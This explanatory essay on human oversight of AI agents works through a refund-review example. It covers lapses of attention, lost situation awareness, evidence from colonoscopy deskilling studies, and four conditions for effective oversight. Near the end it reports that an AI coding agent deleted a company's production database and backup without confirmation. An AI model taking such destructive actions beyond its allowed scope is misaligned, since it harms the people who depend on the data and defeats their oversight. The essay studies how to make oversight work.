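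Another option is to limit how many decisions she reviews. In the earlier example, software showed her only 200 of the 1,000 decisions, and she caught about 10 of the 20 faulty ones. To do as well by reading all 1,000, she would have to catch about half of the errors. The limit therefore helps if the full load would tire her so much that she caught less than half of them. But if the software chose the 200 decisions at random, they would include only about four faulty ones, and she would catch two or three. The limit would then help only if her catch rate on the full load fell below 13%.

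Software could also monitor reviewers for signs of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when more is at stake. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a case open without reviewing it.

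### Losing track of the work

*Situation awareness* is noticing what is happening and understanding what it means. Even an overseer who reads every request carefully can lose it if she lacks the background to judge them.

Suppose the retailer's courier starts leaving parcels in porches and recording them as delivered. A support lead who still answered customers would hear about it within days. If the agent answers every customer, she sees only its separate requests to refuse claims for missing parcels, each with a delivery record that looks fine, and she might approve them all.

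Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. The developers also assumed an agent would follow its plan. Programming differs from refund work, but people in both jobs can become less familiar with details they no longer handle.

One remedy is to group related actions, so that the support lead reviews 15 refused parcel claims from one week together instead of approving each refusal separately. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, partly because it makes related actions easier to evaluate, but they don't report a test of it. The lead can still miss a bad decision among many good ones.

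A more demanding remedy is to leave some of the work with people. The support lead's team could handle all missing parcels while the agent handled late returns. Research on human and AI performance gives this some support. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found significantly better results where people and AI divided the labour, but it can't show that the division caused the improvement. The experiments in both analyses measured performance on the task, not whether keeping some cases helps a manager to oversee the rest.

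### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor moves the camera.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

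Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Other changes to the way they worked could have affected the results. Osmani also argues that three months seems a short time for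 doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may only have changed their habits.

The doctors' total workload may have risen less than it appears from these numbers, which makes the workload objection less clear-cut. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended, which freed capacity for them. But the suspension also let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not account for.

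Another reason for caution is that the detection rate *with* AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the software helps doctors find adenomas, the lack of an increase suggests that something besides a loss of unaided skill may have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest declines, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

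van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, object to the word "deskilling". They think doctors may have redirected their attention to other parts of the examination, such as seeing the whole bowel wall, and that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. That is a fair point about policy, but the patients in question were examined without AI, so they needed those skills. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs proper trials.

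A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
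| When the later unaided examinations took place | While the centre used AI on other days | After the doctor had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp (growth) of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% → 22.4% | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors, before and after | Not included | 31.9% → 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose to 39.5% with AI, while the experienced doctors' rate didn't improve. Neither change was statistically significant.

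Pedersen and colleagues think the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But the trial has its own weaknesses. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, doctors judged polyp size by eye, and they may have improved with time whether or not they used AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

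*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a three-year study, calls that study's results reassuring. Doctors' unaided detection rates held up after their centre introduced AI, but Pedersen and colleagues note that experience could also explain this. It remains uncertain whether using AI makes doctors lose this skill.

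The usual recommendation is regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose it for people who oversee agents, and van de Sande and colleagues propose it for doctors. The latter also propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. Neither group tests whether the practice works, and the Polish study gives a reason to doubt it. Its doctors still did 47% of examinations without AI after AI was introduced. If AI did cause the decline, working without it on alternate days was not enough to keep the decline from happening.

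Practice with feedback might work better. The support lead could decide 20 difficult past requests each month without seeing what the agent did, then compare her answers with decisions that two experienced colleagues agreed on. Refund work may also be easier to relearn than spotting growths on a moving image, because she can look up the policy. But she might lose the ability to tell when the policy doesn't fit the case.

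### What an overseer needs

An alert and skilled overseer can still be powerless. Sterz and colleagues, who take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, argue that it is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. They define these conditions broadly because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight.

| Condition | Meaning | What the support lead needs | What could undermine it |
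|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | A way to hold a refund before the money leaves | A "stop" button that works only after payment |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | The order record, the photo and the current policy | Seeing only the agent's own summary |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Rest, and enough time for each case | Exhaustion or dull work |
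| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Credit for finding mistakes | A bonus for a high closure rate |

Lapses of attention mainly affect an overseer's self-control, while losing skill or situation awareness reduces epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues think automation bias can undermine both, as well as the overseer's intentions. Practice and rest can't make up for software that doesn't give the overseer causal power.

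Aquino reports that in April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backup of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The founder, Jeremy Crane, is an experienced developer and was at his computer at the time. More training in spotting errors would hardly have helped him, but a hard limit on deletions might have.

Of the conditions for effective oversight, a manager's intentions are the one her employer is most likely to undermine. Sterz and colleagues describe the conflict an HR manager faces when she has to prevent unfair hiring decisions but also invite only the strongest candidates. The support lead would face a similar conflict if her bonus depended on how many refund requests the agent closed, because each case she took back from it would cost her money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person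 who oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. A small firm may therefore need someone from another team to check a sample of the output.

Knowing that she may have to explain her decisions could make the overseer more careful. But if she has to write a report whenever she overrules the agent, and not when she agrees with it, she may approve decisions she doubts. The retailer could instead require a short reason for a random sample of both kinds of decision.

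The four conditions define effective oversight but have not been established by measurement, and effectiveness is a matter of degree. They can still help identify what an oversight arrangement is missing, including where Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on design workshops, connects the conditions with the quality of the overseer's job, suggesting that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though a designer can't guarantee them.

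### Whether the problem will solve itself

Mitchell and colleagues discuss three reasons to expect less trouble in future. People may adapt, as they did to search engines. Better explanations and records may make errors easier to see. Or agents may become so reliable that they need little oversight.

On adaptation, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial is modest evidence on the other side, since its doctors showed no clear loss once they stopped using AI. But its software only marked the screen and the doctors still carried out every examination, while a support lead whose agent decides most refunds may go weeks without deciding any.

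They partly agree about better tools and recommend several themselves. Their main objection is that an explanation helps only if people examine it, and it can also anchor people's judgment. Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people working with AI improved more over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Better tools also can't fix shifts that are too long or bonuses that reward approval.

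The argument from reliability is harder to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated agents that need no oversight, and that safety rules still require it. They answer the claim that oversight will become unnecessary, but not the weaker claim that a better agent can make up for a worse overseer. In the example of 1,000 refund decisions, seven errors get past the support lead. If a better agent made only five errors and she caught none of them, customers would be slightly better off even though her oversight had failed completely.

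This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. Bainbridge's irony matters most if the remaining five are the strange and expensive cases, such as an organised fraud that the agent has never seen. The retailer should therefore track the cost of its errors as well as their number. As the agent improves, the retailer could stop asking the support lead to approve routine refunds and have her decide the largest and most unusual claims from the start. This would also keep her in practice.
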